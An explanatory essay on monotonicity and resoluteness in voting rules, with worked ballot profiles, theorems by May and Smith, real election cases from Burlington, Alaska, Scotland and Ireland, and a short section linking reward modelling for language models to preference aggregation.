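# Monotonicity and Resoluteness in Voting Rules and in Learning from Human Preferences

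## Voting rules and the two properties in question

A voting rule is monotonic if raising a winning candidate on some ballots, while nothing else changes, never makes that candidate lose. A rule is resolute if it always returns exactly one winner. The two-round system that France uses to elect its president is not monotonic. No rule that treats all voters and all candidates alike can be resolute for every size of electorate, because such a rule must produce a tie when two voters disagree about two candidates.

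Such properties belong to social choice theory, the formal study of how a group can turn many individual opinions into one decision. Its founders, Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet, argued in eighteenth-century France about who should win when there are more than two candidates. The field grew rapidly in the twentieth century with the work of Kenneth Arrow, Amartya Sen and Duncan Black, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* recounts. It has since spread from economics and political science into computer science, where some researchers now apply it to training language models, which requires combining many people's judgments of a model's answers into a single standard for a good answer.

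### Ballots, margins and cycles

In most of voting theory, a ballot ranks all the candidates without ties. The ballot ABC ranks A first, B second and C third. A profile is the full list of ballots. Grossi (2021), in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, defines a voting rule as a function that assigns a non-empty set of winning candidates to every possible profile. If there are several winners, they tie.

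The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* works with a profile of seventeen ballots that is small enough to check by hand:

| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 6 | ABC |
| 5 | CAB |
| 4 | BCA |
| 2 | BAC |

One thing to work out from a profile is how any two candidates would fare head to head. Eleven of these voters rank A above B (the six with ABC and the five with CAB) and six rank B above A. The margin of A over B is the difference, 5. In general, with n voters,

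margin of x over y = (voters who rank x above y) − (voters who rank y above x) = 2 × (voters who rank x above y) − n.

It follows that an odd number of voters can never produce a head-to-head tie, since the margin is then odd and cannot be zero.

A Condorcet winner is a candidate who beats every other candidate in a head-to-head majority vote. The seventeen ballots have no Condorcet winner. A beats B by 11 to 6, B beats C by 12 to 5, and C beats A by 9 to 8, so the majority preferences form a cycle even though each voter's ranking is consistent. This can happen because the majorities consist of different people. Only the six ABC voters belong to both the majority for A over B and the one for B over C. Only the two BAC voters also rank A above C, which makes eight, one short of a majority. The smallest example of such a cycle has three voters with the ballots ABC, BCA and CAB, where each candidate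 beats one rival by 2 to 1 and loses to the other by the same score.

### Monotonicity and resoluteness

Informally, monotonicity means that more support should not hurt a candidate. A rule is monotonic if, whenever x is among the winners, x remains among them after some ballots are changed only by moving x up past one or more candidates. The other candidates must keep their order relative to one another. Changing BAC or BCA to ABC therefore counts as raising A. Changing BCA to ACB does not qualify, because it also reverses B and C, and that reversal might be what changes the result.

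Monotonicity matters to voters because someone who wants A to win should be able to put A first without working out whether that will make A lose. Grossi sets his students an exercise on a two-candidate rule that forces voters to make this calculation. The rule elects A if the number of A's supporters is odd, and otherwise elects B. With three voters, A wins with one supporter, loses with two and wins again with three. Nobody would adopt this rule, but it gives a definite answer for every profile and meets the definition of a voting rule.

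A rule is resolute if it returns exactly one winner for every profile, and irresolute if it sometimes returns a tied set. Resoluteness matters in practice because a single office needs one holder, and a list of joint winners gives little help to a committee that has to act. Some irresolute rules narrow the field less than others. One very cautious rule elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise declares a tie among all the candidates, so on the seventeen ballots above it returns A, B and C, eliminating no one. The usual remedy is a tie-breaker. *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (2026), which compares a long list of rules by simulation, breaks ties in favour of the candidate with the lower number. This produces a single winner but treats the candidates unequally.

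The two properties are easy to satisfy on their own. A dictatorship, which elects whoever is first on one particular voter's ballot, is both monotonic and resolute. So is the rule that elects A no matter how anyone votes. The pair becomes interesting when we try to combine it with minimal conditions of fairness and good sense, three of which come up constantly.

- Anonymity: the rule treats all voters alike. If two voters swap ballots, the result stays the same, so only the number of voters behind each ranking matters.
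- Neutrality: the rule treats all candidates alike. If two candidates swap names on every ballot, they swap places in the result as well.
- Pareto efficiency: if every voter ranks y above x, then x is not among the winners.

The dictatorship lacks anonymity, and the rule that always elects A lacks neutrality and Pareto efficiency. *Characterizing the Plurality Rule via Clone Invariance* (2026) contains milder violations of anonymity and neutrality. Giving some voters' first places more weight than others' violates anonymity but not neutrality, and giving some candidates' first places more weight than others' violates neutrality but not anonymity.

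Conditions like these are useful because they narrow down the enormous number of possible rules. Even with three voters and two candidates, there are eight profiles, and a rule can return A, B or a tie for each, so there are 3⁸ = 6,561 possible rules. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that with two candidates and an odd number of voters, majority rule is the only rule that is resolute, anonymous, neutral and monotonic.

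Suppose that with seventeen voters such a rule elected A with 6 votes against B's 11. By anonymity, any six voters would be enough to elect A. By neutrality, any six would also be enough to elect B, so A must lose whenever A has 11 votes and B has 6. But A can go from 6 votes to 11 just by gaining supporters, and under monotonicity that cannot make a winner lose. So the rule cannot elect the candidate with fewer votes. The argument needs each condition. Without monotonicity, for instance, the odd-number rule from Grossi's exercise would also qualify, since it is anonymous, neutral and resolute when the number of voters is odd.

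With two candidates and an odd number of voters, majority rule has both properties. With an even number of voters, the candidates can tie, in which case majority rule returns both. With three or more candidates, it is not even clear what the equivalent of majority rule would be.

### How six common rules count

There are many candidates for that role, and they give different answers. Another profile from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this time with 21 voters, separates six of the best-known rules into three camps:

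| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 1 | ABC |
| 7 | ACB |
| 7 | BCA |
| 6 | CBA |

Plurality counts only the first place on each ballot, and the candidate with the most first places wins. Here A has 8, B has 7 and C has 6, so A wins even though 13 of the 21 voters rank A last.

The Borda count uses the whole ballot. With three candidates, a first place is worth two points, a second place one point and a last place nothing; with m candidates, the points run from m − 1 down to 0. C wins with 26 points, ahead of B with 21 and A with 16. Adding up the votes a candidate receives in all the head-to-head contests gives the same totals. For example, thirteen voters rank C above A and thirteen rank C above B, which makes 26. Borda scores can therefore be calculated from the pairwise tallies alone.

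Copeland's rule scores each candidate by the number of rivals they beat head-to-head minus the number they lose to, and the candidate with the highest score wins. A narrow victory counts as much as a landslide. In the 21-voter profile, C beats both A and B and wins with a score of 2, against 0 for B and −2 for A.

Minimax also uses the head-to-head contests but takes account of their margins. It elects the candidate whose largest defeat is the smallest. A Condorcet winner has no defeats, so it always wins under minimax, as it does under Copeland's rule. In this profile the Condorcet winner C wins again, while A and B each have a defeat by a margin of 5.

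Under plurality with a runoff, a candidate with more than half of the first places wins outright. If there is none, the two candidates with the most first places go to a second round, and a majority vote decides between them. Here C drops out with 6 first places, the six CBA voters vote for B, and B beats A by 13 to 8.

Instant-runoff voting eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, transfers that candidate's ballots to the next remaining candidate on each, and repeats the count until someone has a majority. *Recursive Borda Aggregation* (2026) notes that the method is also called the alternative vote, Hare's rule and, among computer scientists, STV (single transferable vote). Americans call it ranked-choice voting. With three candidates, it gives the same result as plurality with a runoff, so B wins here too.

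With four candidates, a top-two runoff and instant-runoff voting can elect different winners. Suppose 7 voters rank the candidates ABCD, 5 rank them BCDA, 4 rank them DBCA and 3 rank them CDAB. In a top-two runoff, A beats B by 10 to 9. Instant-runoff voting eliminates C first, which raises D's total from 4 votes to 7. It then eliminates B, which has 5 votes, and D beats A by 12 to 7.

The following table sets the results for the 21 ballots beside those for the seventeen ballots with the majority cycle.

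| Rule | 21 ballots | 17 ballots |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | A | A and B tie |
| Borda | C | A |
| Copeland | C | A, B and C tie |
| Minimax | C | A |
| Plurality with a runoff | B | A |
| Instant-runoff voting | B | A |

On the 21 ballots, every candidate wins under at least one rule. All of these rules are anonymous and neutral, so the disagreement does not come from any rule favouring particular voters or candidates. Rules can disagree even more than this. The American Mathematical Society's *Voting and Elections* has a 55-voter election in which five methods produce five different winners.

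On the seventeen ballots, four of the rules elect A and the other two end in ties. Plurality ties A and B, which have six first places each. Copeland's rule ties all three candidates, since each has one pairwise victory and one defeat. The Borda count elects A with 19 points, against 18 for B and 14 for C. Minimax elects A because A's only defeat is by a margin of 1, while B loses to A by 5 and C loses to B by 7. Both elimination methods remove C, which has only five first places, and A then beats B by 11 to 6.

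None of the six rules is resolute without a tie-breaker, and only the two elimination methods among them fail monotonicity. Rules based on head-to-head contests can also fail it. *BallotRank* (2026) proposes a method that relies on pairwise margins, as minimax does, and reports that the method violates monotonicity, which minimax satisfies.

### Training on human comparisons

Developers of language models face a version of the same problem when they train on human feedback. In the standard procedure, which *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) sets out in detail, people compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. The developers then fit a reward model to these comparisons. This is a function that gives each answer a numerical score, usually on the assumption that the probability of someone choosing one answer over another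 depends on the difference between the two scores. Finally, they train the policy, the probability distribution from which the language model draws its answers, to favour answers with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. If everyone making the comparisons had the same standard and only occasionally made mistakes, the scores would estimate that standard, much as averaging repeated measurements estimates a length. But people often have different standards. For example, some may want a blunt answer to a medical question and others a cautious one. A single set of scores must still place one answer above the other or declare them equal, and the fitting method determines how much each group counts. Halpern and colleagues argue that reward modelling is then a form of preference aggregation, even if nobody deliberately chose the aggregation rule. Majority cycles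 can also occur. If three equally large groups rank three answers ABC, BCA and CAB, each answer loses to another by two to one, and no assignment of scores can reproduce these majorities.

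## How elimination rounds make support harmful

Instant-runoff voting elects A on the seventeen ballots from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Suppose the two voters with the ballot BAC decide they like A best and change their ballots to ABC, while nobody else changes anything.

| Ballot | Voters before | Voters after |
|---|---|---|
| ABC | 6 | 8 |
| CAB | 5 | 5 |
| BCA | 4 | 4 |
| BAC | 2 | 0 |

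Before the change, C drops out with five first-place votes, and A beats B by 11 to 6. After the change, A has eight first-place votes, C has five and B has four. A is one vote short of a majority, so the count goes to a second round. This time B drops out and the four BCA ballots pass to C, who beats A by 9 to 8.

C would also have beaten A by 9 to 8 before the change. The two voters ranked A above C all along, so raising A made no difference to that contest. No one changed their ranking of B and C either, so the only head-to-head result that changed was A against B, from 11–6 to 13–4 in A's favour. A lost because it now faced C in the final instead of B.

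A loses here because B loses first places. If the two BAC voters had kept their ballots and two new voters had cast ABC, A would have had eight first places, B six and C five, and A would have beaten B by 13 to 6. If the two BAC voters had not voted, B would have been eliminated first, with four first places, and A would have lost to C by 9 to 6. With the other ballots unchanged, A wins only if these two voters vote and rank B first.

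No tie-breaking rule can prevent this. If only one of the two voters raises A, then B and C tie for last with five first places each. If the tie-breaker removes B, then C wins, so the first voter's change is enough to defeat A. If it removes C, then A wins, but the second voter's change then defeats A.

The same two profiles also show the opposite failure, in which a candidate wins by losing support. C wins on the changed ballots, but if two of the eight ABC voters lower A to second place, behind B, A wins instead. Miller (2012), in *Closeness Matters*, calls the two directions upward and downward monotonicity failure and points out that they are one phenomenon, since any pair of profiles that shows the first also shows the second in reverse. The two ABC voters can elect their favourite by ranking B above A, whereas if they vote honestly they get C, whom they like least.

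### When it can happen with three candidates

Let W be the winner, R the runner-up, and E the candidate eliminated first. Let w, r and e be the numbers of voters who rank W, R and E first, and let n be the total number of voters, so w + r + e = n.

Only ballots with R on top can produce an upward failure. Raising W from third place to second leaves every first place where it was, so W meets R in the final again and does at least as well. Taking first places from E does not help either, because E was going out anyway. So suppose that k voters who had R first now put W first. Two things must then be true:

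1. R falls below E, so r − k < e.
2. E beats W head to head on the new ballots.

In the new final, E has its own e ballots and at most all of the r − k ballots that R still had. Since r − k is less than e, E's total is less than 2e. To win, E needs more than n/2 votes. Therefore 2e > n/2, which means

e > n/4.

E must hold more than a quarter of the first places. On the seventeen ballots, a quarter is 4.25, and C has 5. Since E has the fewest first places, the other two candidates also hold more than a quarter each, so nobody has half. An upward failure with three candidates therefore requires a fairly even race.

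Miller gives two conditions that are jointly necessary and sufficient when the electorate is large: E has more than a quarter of the first places, and E beats W head to head on the original ballots. These are easier to check than the pair above because nobody has to search for the right ballots to change. It is less obvious that they are sufficient. RWE ballots are the convenient ones to change, because these voters already prefer W to E, so raising W loses E no votes in the final. If there are enough of them to put R behind E, changing them produces the failure. This happens in the seventeen-ballot example, where the two BAC ballots are just enough. If there are too few, some REW ballots must change too, and each of these moves a vote from E to W in the final. But every ballot R has left then puts E second, so they all transfer to E. R can be left with just fewer first places than E, so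 E's total can be almost twice its own first places. That is still a majority if E has more than a quarter of the first places in a large electorate.

Miller's second condition means that W cannot be a Condorcet winner, but it does not require a majority cycle. W beats R and E beats W, so there is a cycle only if R beats E, as on the seventeen ballots. If E beats R, then E is the Condorcet winner and has been eliminated.

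This second case arises naturally when voters see the candidates as standing on a line from left to right, so that nobody ranks the middle one last. Miller shows that an upward failure is then possible exactly when the centrist is eliminated first with more than a quarter of the first-place votes. He finds a similar condition for elections in which two candidates appeal to the same camp and nobody ranks the third candidate second. There the failure is possible when the first candidate eliminated is one of the similar pair, would have beaten the other head-to-head, and had more than a quarter of the first-place votes. Reformers often recommend instant-runoff voting for this sort of election because, under plurality, the third candidate could win with 40 percent when the other two split the majority. Instant-runoff voting prevents that, but gaining support may still make one of the two similar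 candidates lose to the other.

The conditions for a downward failure look different because they describe the other profile of the pair. R, who lost the final, must win after some voters lower R. Slightly more than w − e ballots must change from REW to ERW, so that E overtakes W and W is eliminated first. R must stay ahead of W despite losing these first places, so r − (w − e) > w. Since r + e = n − w, this simplifies to w < n/3. Finally, R must beat E. By then E has about w first places and will receive W's ballots that put E second, and the sum of the two must be below n/2. Miller gives the same conditions using different letters. The changed seventeen-ballot profile meets them because C wins with 5 first places, which is less than a third of the voters (5.67), and none of C's ballots put B second.

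A single profile can be open to both failures. In one of Miller's examples, with the candidates renamed, 38 voters rank the candidates BCA, 32 rank them ABC and 30 rank them CAB. C drops out and A beats B by 62 to 38. If nine of the BCA voters move A to the top, B drops out and C beats A by 59 to 41. If only three of the BCA voters change their ballots, and they rank CBA instead, A drops out and B beats C by 67 to 33. The BCA voters like A least, so they prefer both of these outcomes to the original one.

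### Smith's theorem

Counting only first places is a crude way to decide who goes out, but a better score would not solve the problem. Scoring elimination rules repeatedly eliminate the candidate with the lowest score from ballot positions. Sanver and Zwicker (2006), in *One-way monotonicity as a form of strategy-proofness*, credit Smith (1973) with the result that all such rules fail monotonicity. Smith considered runoff systems in general in *Aggregation of Preferences with Variable Electorate*.

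With three candidates, any such score can be written as one point for a first place, t points for a second place and nothing for a last place, where t is from 0 to 1. If t is 0, the rule is instant-runoff voting. If t is ½, it eliminates the candidate with the lowest Borda count, and if t is 1, it eliminates the candidate with the most last places. Smith's proof uses a single election with 37 voters, six of whom raise A past B.

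| Ballot | Voters before | Voters after |
|---|---|---|
| ABC | 10 | 13 |
| BCA | 9 | 9 |
| CAB | 8 | 11 |
| ACB | 4 | 4 |
| BAC | 3 | 0 |
| CBA | 3 | 0 |

The scores come out as follows.

| Candidate | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| A | 14 + 11t | 17 + 11t |
| B | 12 + 13t | 9 + 13t |
| C | 11 + 13t | 11 + 13t |

Before the change, C has the lowest score whatever t is, so C drops out and A beats B by 22 to 15. After the change, B has the lowest score whatever t is, so B drops out and C beats A by 20 to 17.

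The example works for every t because it changes two kinds of ballot in equal numbers. B loses 1 − t points when a BAC ballot becomes ABC, and t points when a CBA ballot becomes CAB. Three changes of each kind therefore take exactly 3 points from B, whatever the value of t, so B drops from one point above C to two points below. C's score does not change. C's head-to-head result against A does not change either, because all six voters keep A and C in the same order. If the six voters change their ballots one at a time, at some point a single voter's added support for A stops A from winning. Adding candidates whom everyone ranks below these three does not affect the example, because those candidates are eliminated first.

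### What the other elimination rules eliminate on

The best-known elimination rules differ in the score they use and in how many candidates they remove at a time. *Eliminating the Weakest Link* (2012) classifies them similarly, by the rule that supplies the score and the criterion for elimination.

| Rule | Who goes out |
|---|---|
| Instant-runoff voting | The candidate with the fewest first places |
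| Plurality with a runoff | Everyone but the two candidates with the most first places, all at once |
| Coombs | The candidate with the most last places, unless someone has a majority of first places |
| Baldwin | The candidate with the lowest Borda score |
| Nanson | Every candidate whose Borda score is average or lower |

All of them except plurality with a runoff recalculate the scores for the remaining candidates after each round.

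Plurality with a runoff gives the same results as instant-runoff voting when there are three candidates, so it also fails on the seventeen ballots. Felsenthal and Nurmi report in *Monotonicity violations by Borda's elimination and Nanson's rules* that some forty countries elect their presidents by this rule. If voters return to the polls for the second round, the first-round shift from B to A does the same damage, as long as their preferences haven't changed.

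Coombs's rule differs from plain elimination by last places in that it stops as soon as someone has a majority of first places. Felsenthal and Nurmi show that this can change the winner. If 26 voters have ABC, 25 have ACB, 25 have BCA and 24 have CBA, then A has 51 first places and 49 last places. Coombs's rule elects A, while plain elimination removes A immediately and then elects B. The stopping condition does not make Coombs's rule monotonic, though. In Smith's election, nobody has the 19 first places needed to stop the count before or after the change. Before the change, C is eliminated with 13 last places, against 12 each for A and B. After the change, B is eliminated with 15, and A loses to C.

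Baldwin's rule seems safer, since the Borda score reflects every position on the ballot. It also never eliminates a Condorcet winner. Borda scores add up head-to-head votes, so a candidate who wins more than half the votes in every contest must score above average, and so it never comes last. Raising a Condorcet winner on some ballots leaves it a Condorcet winner, so under Baldwin's rule, raising the winning candidate can make it lose only when there is no Condorcet winner. Instant-runoff voting can eliminate a Condorcet winner, as the case of the eliminated centrist shows.

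Baldwin's rule does not fail monotonicity on the seventeen ballots, because C has the lowest Borda score both before and after the change. It does fail on a 20-ballot example that Felsenthal and Nurmi take from Peter Fishburn: 8 ABC, 5 BCA, 5 CAB and 2 CBA. The Borda scores are 21 for A, 20 for B and 19 for C, so C drops out and A beats B by 13 to 7. If the two CBA voters raise A above B, the scores become 23 for A, 18 for B and 19 for C, so B drops out and C beats A by 12 to 8.

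Under Baldwin's rule, even new voters who rank A first can make A lose. This cannot happen under instant-runoff voting, because a new first place for A doesn't change the order of B and C. Felsenthal and Nurmi give an example with 5 ABC, 4 BCA and 4 CAB ballots. C drops out with 12 points to B's 13, and A wins. If two more voters cast the ballot ACB, their second places raise C to 14 points, so B drops out instead and C beats A by 8 to 7.

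Nanson's rule uses the same scores, but Felsenthal and Nurmi prove that it cannot fail monotonicity with three candidates. Each ballot is worth three Borda points in total, so with n voters the average score is always n. When voters raise the winner A, A's score goes up, no other candidate's score does, and the average stays the same. Any rival who was at or below the average is therefore eliminated again, so A cannot face a new opponent in the final. This result depends on also eliminating candidates who score exactly the average, a detail that Felsenthal and Nurmi say many descriptions of the rule get wrong.

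A fixed threshold is enough when there is only one elimination to worry about. With four candidates there can be two, and the protection disappears. Felsenthal and Nurmi have an example with 43 voters:

| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 9 | ABDC |
| 5 | ACBD |
| 2 | ACDB |
| 5 | BACD |
| 9 | BDCA |
| 13 | CADB |

The Borda scores are 84 for A, 67 for C, 65 for B and 42 for D. The average is 64.5, so only D goes out. In the second round A has 50 points, C has 42 and B has 37. The new average is 43, so B and C both go out, and A wins without facing C head-to-head. If the five BACD voters put A first instead, B falls to 60 points and goes out with D in the first round. C then beats A by 22 to 21. In the original count, B helped A by staying in long enough for C to fall below the average.

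### Knockout brackets

Sports tournaments also eliminate in rounds, usually without this problem. *Voting Profiles Admitting All Candidates as Knockout Winners* (2024) describes the voting version, in which the organisers arrange the candidates on a board in a fixed order, voters decide each match by majority, and the winner moves on to the next round.

Suppose A wins such a knockout and some voters then raise A. This can change only A's own matches, and only in A's favour. A's later opponents are decided by matches between other candidates, whose order relative to each other is unchanged on every ballot, so A meets the same opponents and beats them again. Schneider, Schvartzman and Weinberg (2016), in *Condorcet-Consistent and Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules*, define a tournament rule as monotone if a player's chance of winning never rises when that player loses a match it would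 have won. They note that any single-elimination bracket meets this definition. A bracket also always elects a Condorcet winner if there is one.

The price is neutrality. With three candidates, one of them has to skip the first round, and on the seventeen ballots that decides everything.

| First match | Final | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B, 11–6 | C beats A, 9–8 | C |
| C beats A, 9–8 | B beats C, 12–5 | B |
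| B beats C, 12–5 | A beats B, 11–6 | A |

The candidate who sits out the first match wins. If the two BAC voters raise A, the score between A and B changes to 13–4 and every winner in the table stays the same. So each of the three brackets is monotonic here, but whoever sets the bracket chooses the winner. Choosing the bracket by lot would treat the candidates alike but leave the result to chance.

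Matches held in sequence can also elect a candidate whom every voter ranks below the same rival, even though the rule is monotonic. Suppose three voters cast the ballots CDAB, ABCD and BCDA. B beats C, A then beats B, and D beats A in the last match, all by 2 to 1. D wins, although all three voters rank C above D.

Adding a group stage to a knockout makes it non-monotonic, as Schneider and colleagues explain with the badminton tournament at the 2012 London Olympics. Teams first played in groups of four, and their group results determined their places in the knockout. An upset left one of the world's best teams with a low seed. Several other teams then tried to lose, because a low seed would let them meet that team as late as possible. Officials disqualified four teams. In a plain knockout, a team cannot gain by losing, because its results do not affect which opponents advance from the other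 matches.

Elimination by scores has the same defect as the group stage. When two voters move A above B without changing how they rank B against C, B's score falls and B can drop below C. Scores are just as sensitive under a scoring rule that counts only once, but the order of the losers does not matter there. If A was ahead of both rivals and has gained points while neither of them has, A is still ahead of both. Under elimination, the order of the losers determines whom A faces next, so ballots that raise A can hurt A by changing which rival survives.

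## How often elimination rules fail in real elections

Adam Graham-Squire and N. Zayatz searched the ballots of 135 American instant-runoff elections, all but one of them in San Francisco and nearby Alameda County, for upward failures. They found one, in the 2009 election for mayor of Burlington, Vermont. The failure rate depends on which elections are counted. It is 0.7 percent of all 135, but most of those ended in the first round because a candidate already had a majority, which rules out a failure. The rate is 2.7 percent among the 37 that went further and 7.7 percent among the 13 that were competitive between three candidates. *Monotonicity Anomalies in Scottish Local Government Elections* (McCune and Graham-Squire, 2023) reports all three figures.

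Published failure rates range from well under 1 percent to more than half, and they measure different things. Some researchers calculate how often a randomly generated profile allows a failure, some look only at close contests between three candidates, and some search the ballots that people actually cast.

A monotonicity failure involves two profiles, but voters cast only one. Researchers therefore count an election if changing some of the actual ballots would have produced an upward or downward failure. Miller prefers to call such an election "vulnerable" to failure. The results look normal on election night because nobody sees the second profile. Miller imagines one exception, in which a recount moves 2 percent of the first-place votes from the second-placed candidate to the winner, and officials then have to announce that the original winner has lost.

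### Simulated electorates

Lepelley, Chantreuil and Berg calculated in 1996 that, with three candidates and a large electorate, 4.51 percent of profiles allow an upward failure and 1.97 percent allow a downward one. They assumed that every division of the voters among the six possible rankings is equally likely. In simulations that Miller cites, where each voter instead picks a ranking at random, the rates rise to 12.16 and 4.95 percent. Millions of independent random choices leave the candidates almost level in every election in that model. A model that Plassmann and Tideman fitted to actual elections gives a rate of only about 1 percent.

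Miller's simulations show how strongly the failure rate depends on the closeness of the election. He generated three samples of 256,000 profiles, each with about 30 million voters. In every sample, the candidates average a third of the first places, but the samples differ in how much the candidates' support varies from profile to profile. The table counts failures in either direction.

| Variation in support | Profiles where all three candidates have over a quarter of first places | Failures among all profiles | Failures among those close profiles |
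|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98.2% | 36.3% | 36.9% |
| Medium | 69.0% | 19.5% | 28.0% |
| High | 48.3% | 12.5% | 25.4% |

The overall rate falls by about two thirds from the first row to the last, mostly because fewer of the contests are close. When Miller sorts the profiles by the last-place candidate's share of first places, the three samples have about the same failure rates. Upward failures are possible in 10 to 15 percent of profiles once that share passes a quarter, and in about 45 percent of the closest contests. Downward failures become noticeable when the share is around 20 percent, and reach about 15 percent of profiles. In the closest contests, more than half of the profiles allow an upward or a downward failure.

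The frequency of failures also depends on the pattern of preferences. In one sample, nobody ranks the centrist last, and the centrist has fewer first places on average than the other two candidates. Only 13.2 percent of these profiles are close, but 80.5 percent of the close ones allow an upward failure, because the centrist is usually eliminated first. If one of the outer candidates is the weak one instead, that share is 9.5 percent.

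Miller also used real results from 2,642 English constituencies at the general elections of 1992 to 2010. Voters there mark only one candidate, so he estimated their second choices from national surveys. With these estimates, 1.7 percent of the contests allow a failure. The rate is 40.2 percent among the 112 close contests, where the last of the three candidates had about a quarter of the vote or more. This higher rate depends heavily on the surveys. It drops to 13.4 percent if he assigns second choices at random, and rises to 50.9 percent if no Labour or Conservative voter ranks the Liberal Democrat last.

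### Burlington and Alaska

When the count in Burlington was down to three candidates, the Republican Kurt Wright had 3,294 votes, the Progressive mayor Bob Kiss had 2,981 and the Democrat Andy Montroll had 2,554. Montroll was eliminated, and Kiss then beat Wright 4,313 to 4,061. Head to head, Montroll would have beaten Kiss by about 590 votes.

Kiss would have lost if about 750 of Wright's voters had ranked Kiss first, since Wright would then have been eliminated instead of Montroll. This works only for certain Wright voters. The 495 who already preferred Kiss to Montroll could have switched without reducing Montroll's margin in the final. About 255 more could have come from those who ranked only Wright, and Montroll would still have beaten Kiss by more than 300 votes. According to Miller, local activists worked this out from the ballots, and the controversy led the city to replace instant-runoff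 voting with plurality voting and a runoff. That rule has the same defect, but its ballots don't record the rankings needed to detect it.

The second case is Alaska's special election for the US House of Representatives in August 2022. In *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House*, Graham-Squire and McCune (2022) reconstructed the ballots for the Democrat Mary Peltola and the Republicans Sarah Palin and Nick Begich. They supposed that 6,000 people who had voted only for Palin had instead ranked Peltola first and Palin second.

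| | Actual ballots | With 6,000 ballots changed |
|---|---|---|
| Peltola, first places | 75,799 | 81,799 |
| Palin, first places | 58,973 | 52,973 |
| Begich, first places | 53,810 | 53,810 |
| Final | Peltola beats Palin, 91,266 to 86,026 | Begich beats Peltola, 87,859 to 85,451 |

The outcome would be the same with somewhat fewer or more than 6,000 changed ballots. Palin falls behind Begich once 5,164 of these ballots change, which is less than 3 percent of the total, and Peltola still loses the final as long as no more than 8,407 change. Peltola could therefore have lost by persuading more of Palin's supporters.

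Begich would have beaten either opponent head to head, as Montroll would have in Burlington. Both were Condorcet winners, but each was eliminated in third place with more than a quarter of the votes. People probably find these two elections unfair largely because the Condorcet winner lost, an objection that doesn't depend on monotonicity.

### What searches of real ballots have found

Graham-Squire and McCune (2023), in *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*, collected the ballots of 182 American elections in which no candidate had a majority of first-place votes. They used programs to search for sets of ballots that would produce a failure if changed. They found upward failures in 2.2 percent of these elections and downward failures in 1.6 percent. Only five elections account for these rates: Burlington, Alaska, a San Francisco supervisor race in 2020, a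 Minneapolis council race in 2021 and an Oakland school board race in 2022. The percentages would be much lower if the database also included elections that ended in the first round.

The San Francisco race is a downward failure, but only narrowly. With three candidates left, Engardio had 14,119 votes, Melgar 11,652 and Nguyen 10,855. Nguyen was eliminated and Melgar won. If 800 voters who ranked Engardio first and Nguyen second had swapped the two, Melgar would have been eliminated instead, and Engardio would have beaten Nguyen by 17,369 to 17,363. On these figures, a swap by any number of these voters from 798 to 802 would make Engardio the winner. With 797, Nguyen only ties with Melgar, and with 803, Engardio only ties with Nguyen.

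Scottish council elections provide a much larger set of ballots. They use the single transferable vote, which fills several seats at once. With V valid ballots and S seats, a candidate needs a quota of V/(S + 1), rounded down, plus one, to win a seat. If nobody reaches the quota, the candidate with the fewest votes is eliminated and those ballots transfer, as in instant-runoff voting. If a candidate exceeds the quota, the surplus also transfers, with each of the candidate's ballots passed on at a fraction of its value.

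In elections with several seats, McCune and Graham-Squire count an upward failure when a candidate who won a seat would have lost it after being raised on some ballots, regardless of who else gains or loses. A downward failure occurs when a candidate who lost would have won a seat after being lowered on some ballots. Many Scottish voters rank only two or three candidates, and some ballots name just one. Changing a vote for X alone into a vote for Y alone lowers X, but it also raises Y above everyone else, so strictly speaking it breaks the rule that nothing else may change. McCune and Graham-Squire count these cases separately, as weak downward failures.

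They searched 1,079 elections from 2012 to 2022, all but 30 of them for more than one seat.

| Type | Elections | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Upward failure | 23 | 2.1% |
| Downward failure | 17, of which 8 weak | 1.6% |
| No-show: some voters would have done better by staying at home | 39 | 3.6% |
| Committee size: a candidate would have won if there had been fewer seats | 9 | 0.8% |

Sixty-two elections, or 5.7 percent, have at least one of the four failures in the table, and this is the figure most likely to be quoted. Only the first two rows are failures of monotonicity as defined here. Five elections appear in both rows, so 35 elections, or 3.2 percent, have a monotonicity failure. These figures are minimums, because no simple test is known for so many candidates and a program can miss a set of ballots that would produce a failure.

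An election for several seats can also violate monotonicity without a close three-way race. In one Aberdeenshire ward in 2017, five candidates stood for four seats, and Morgan lost with 415 first-place votes. Davidson had 1,087, 17 short of the quota, and took a large part of another candidate's surplus in the next round. If 17 of Morgan's voters had put Davidson first, Davidson would have won a seat immediately and taken none of the surplus. Much more of it would have gone to Morgan, who would then have won a seat.

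More recent work on ballot data has mostly addressed other questions. Fox and Bruyns (2025), in *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data*, recounted 421 American elections under five versions of the Borda count, all of them monotonic. *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* (2026) studies a different defect of instant-runoff voting, using elections from Australia, Scotland and the United States.

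### Ireland and France, where there are no ballots to search

Ireland has used the single transferable vote since the 1920s but does not archive the ballots, so Gallagher (2013), in *Monotonicity and non-monotonicity at PR-STV elections*, had to work from the published counts. He looked for cases where the front-runner lost to the second-placed candidate after the third-placed candidate was eliminated, but where moving some of the front-runner's votes to the third would have eliminated the second instead. He then judged from transfer patterns elsewhere whether the front-runner would have beaten the third.

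In Cork North-Central in 2011, Burton had 7,816 votes, Murphy 7,356 and Gilroy 7,293. Gilroy was eliminated, and Murphy then overtook Burton to win the seat. If Burton had lost 64 votes to Gilroy, Murphy would have been eliminated instead, and most of his votes would have gone to Burton, who belonged to the same party. Gallagher found 20 such cases in 1,326 contests in the Republic of Ireland and Northern Ireland between 1922 and 2011, a rate of 1.5 percent. His list includes only front-runners who lost, so any upward failures would add to this total.

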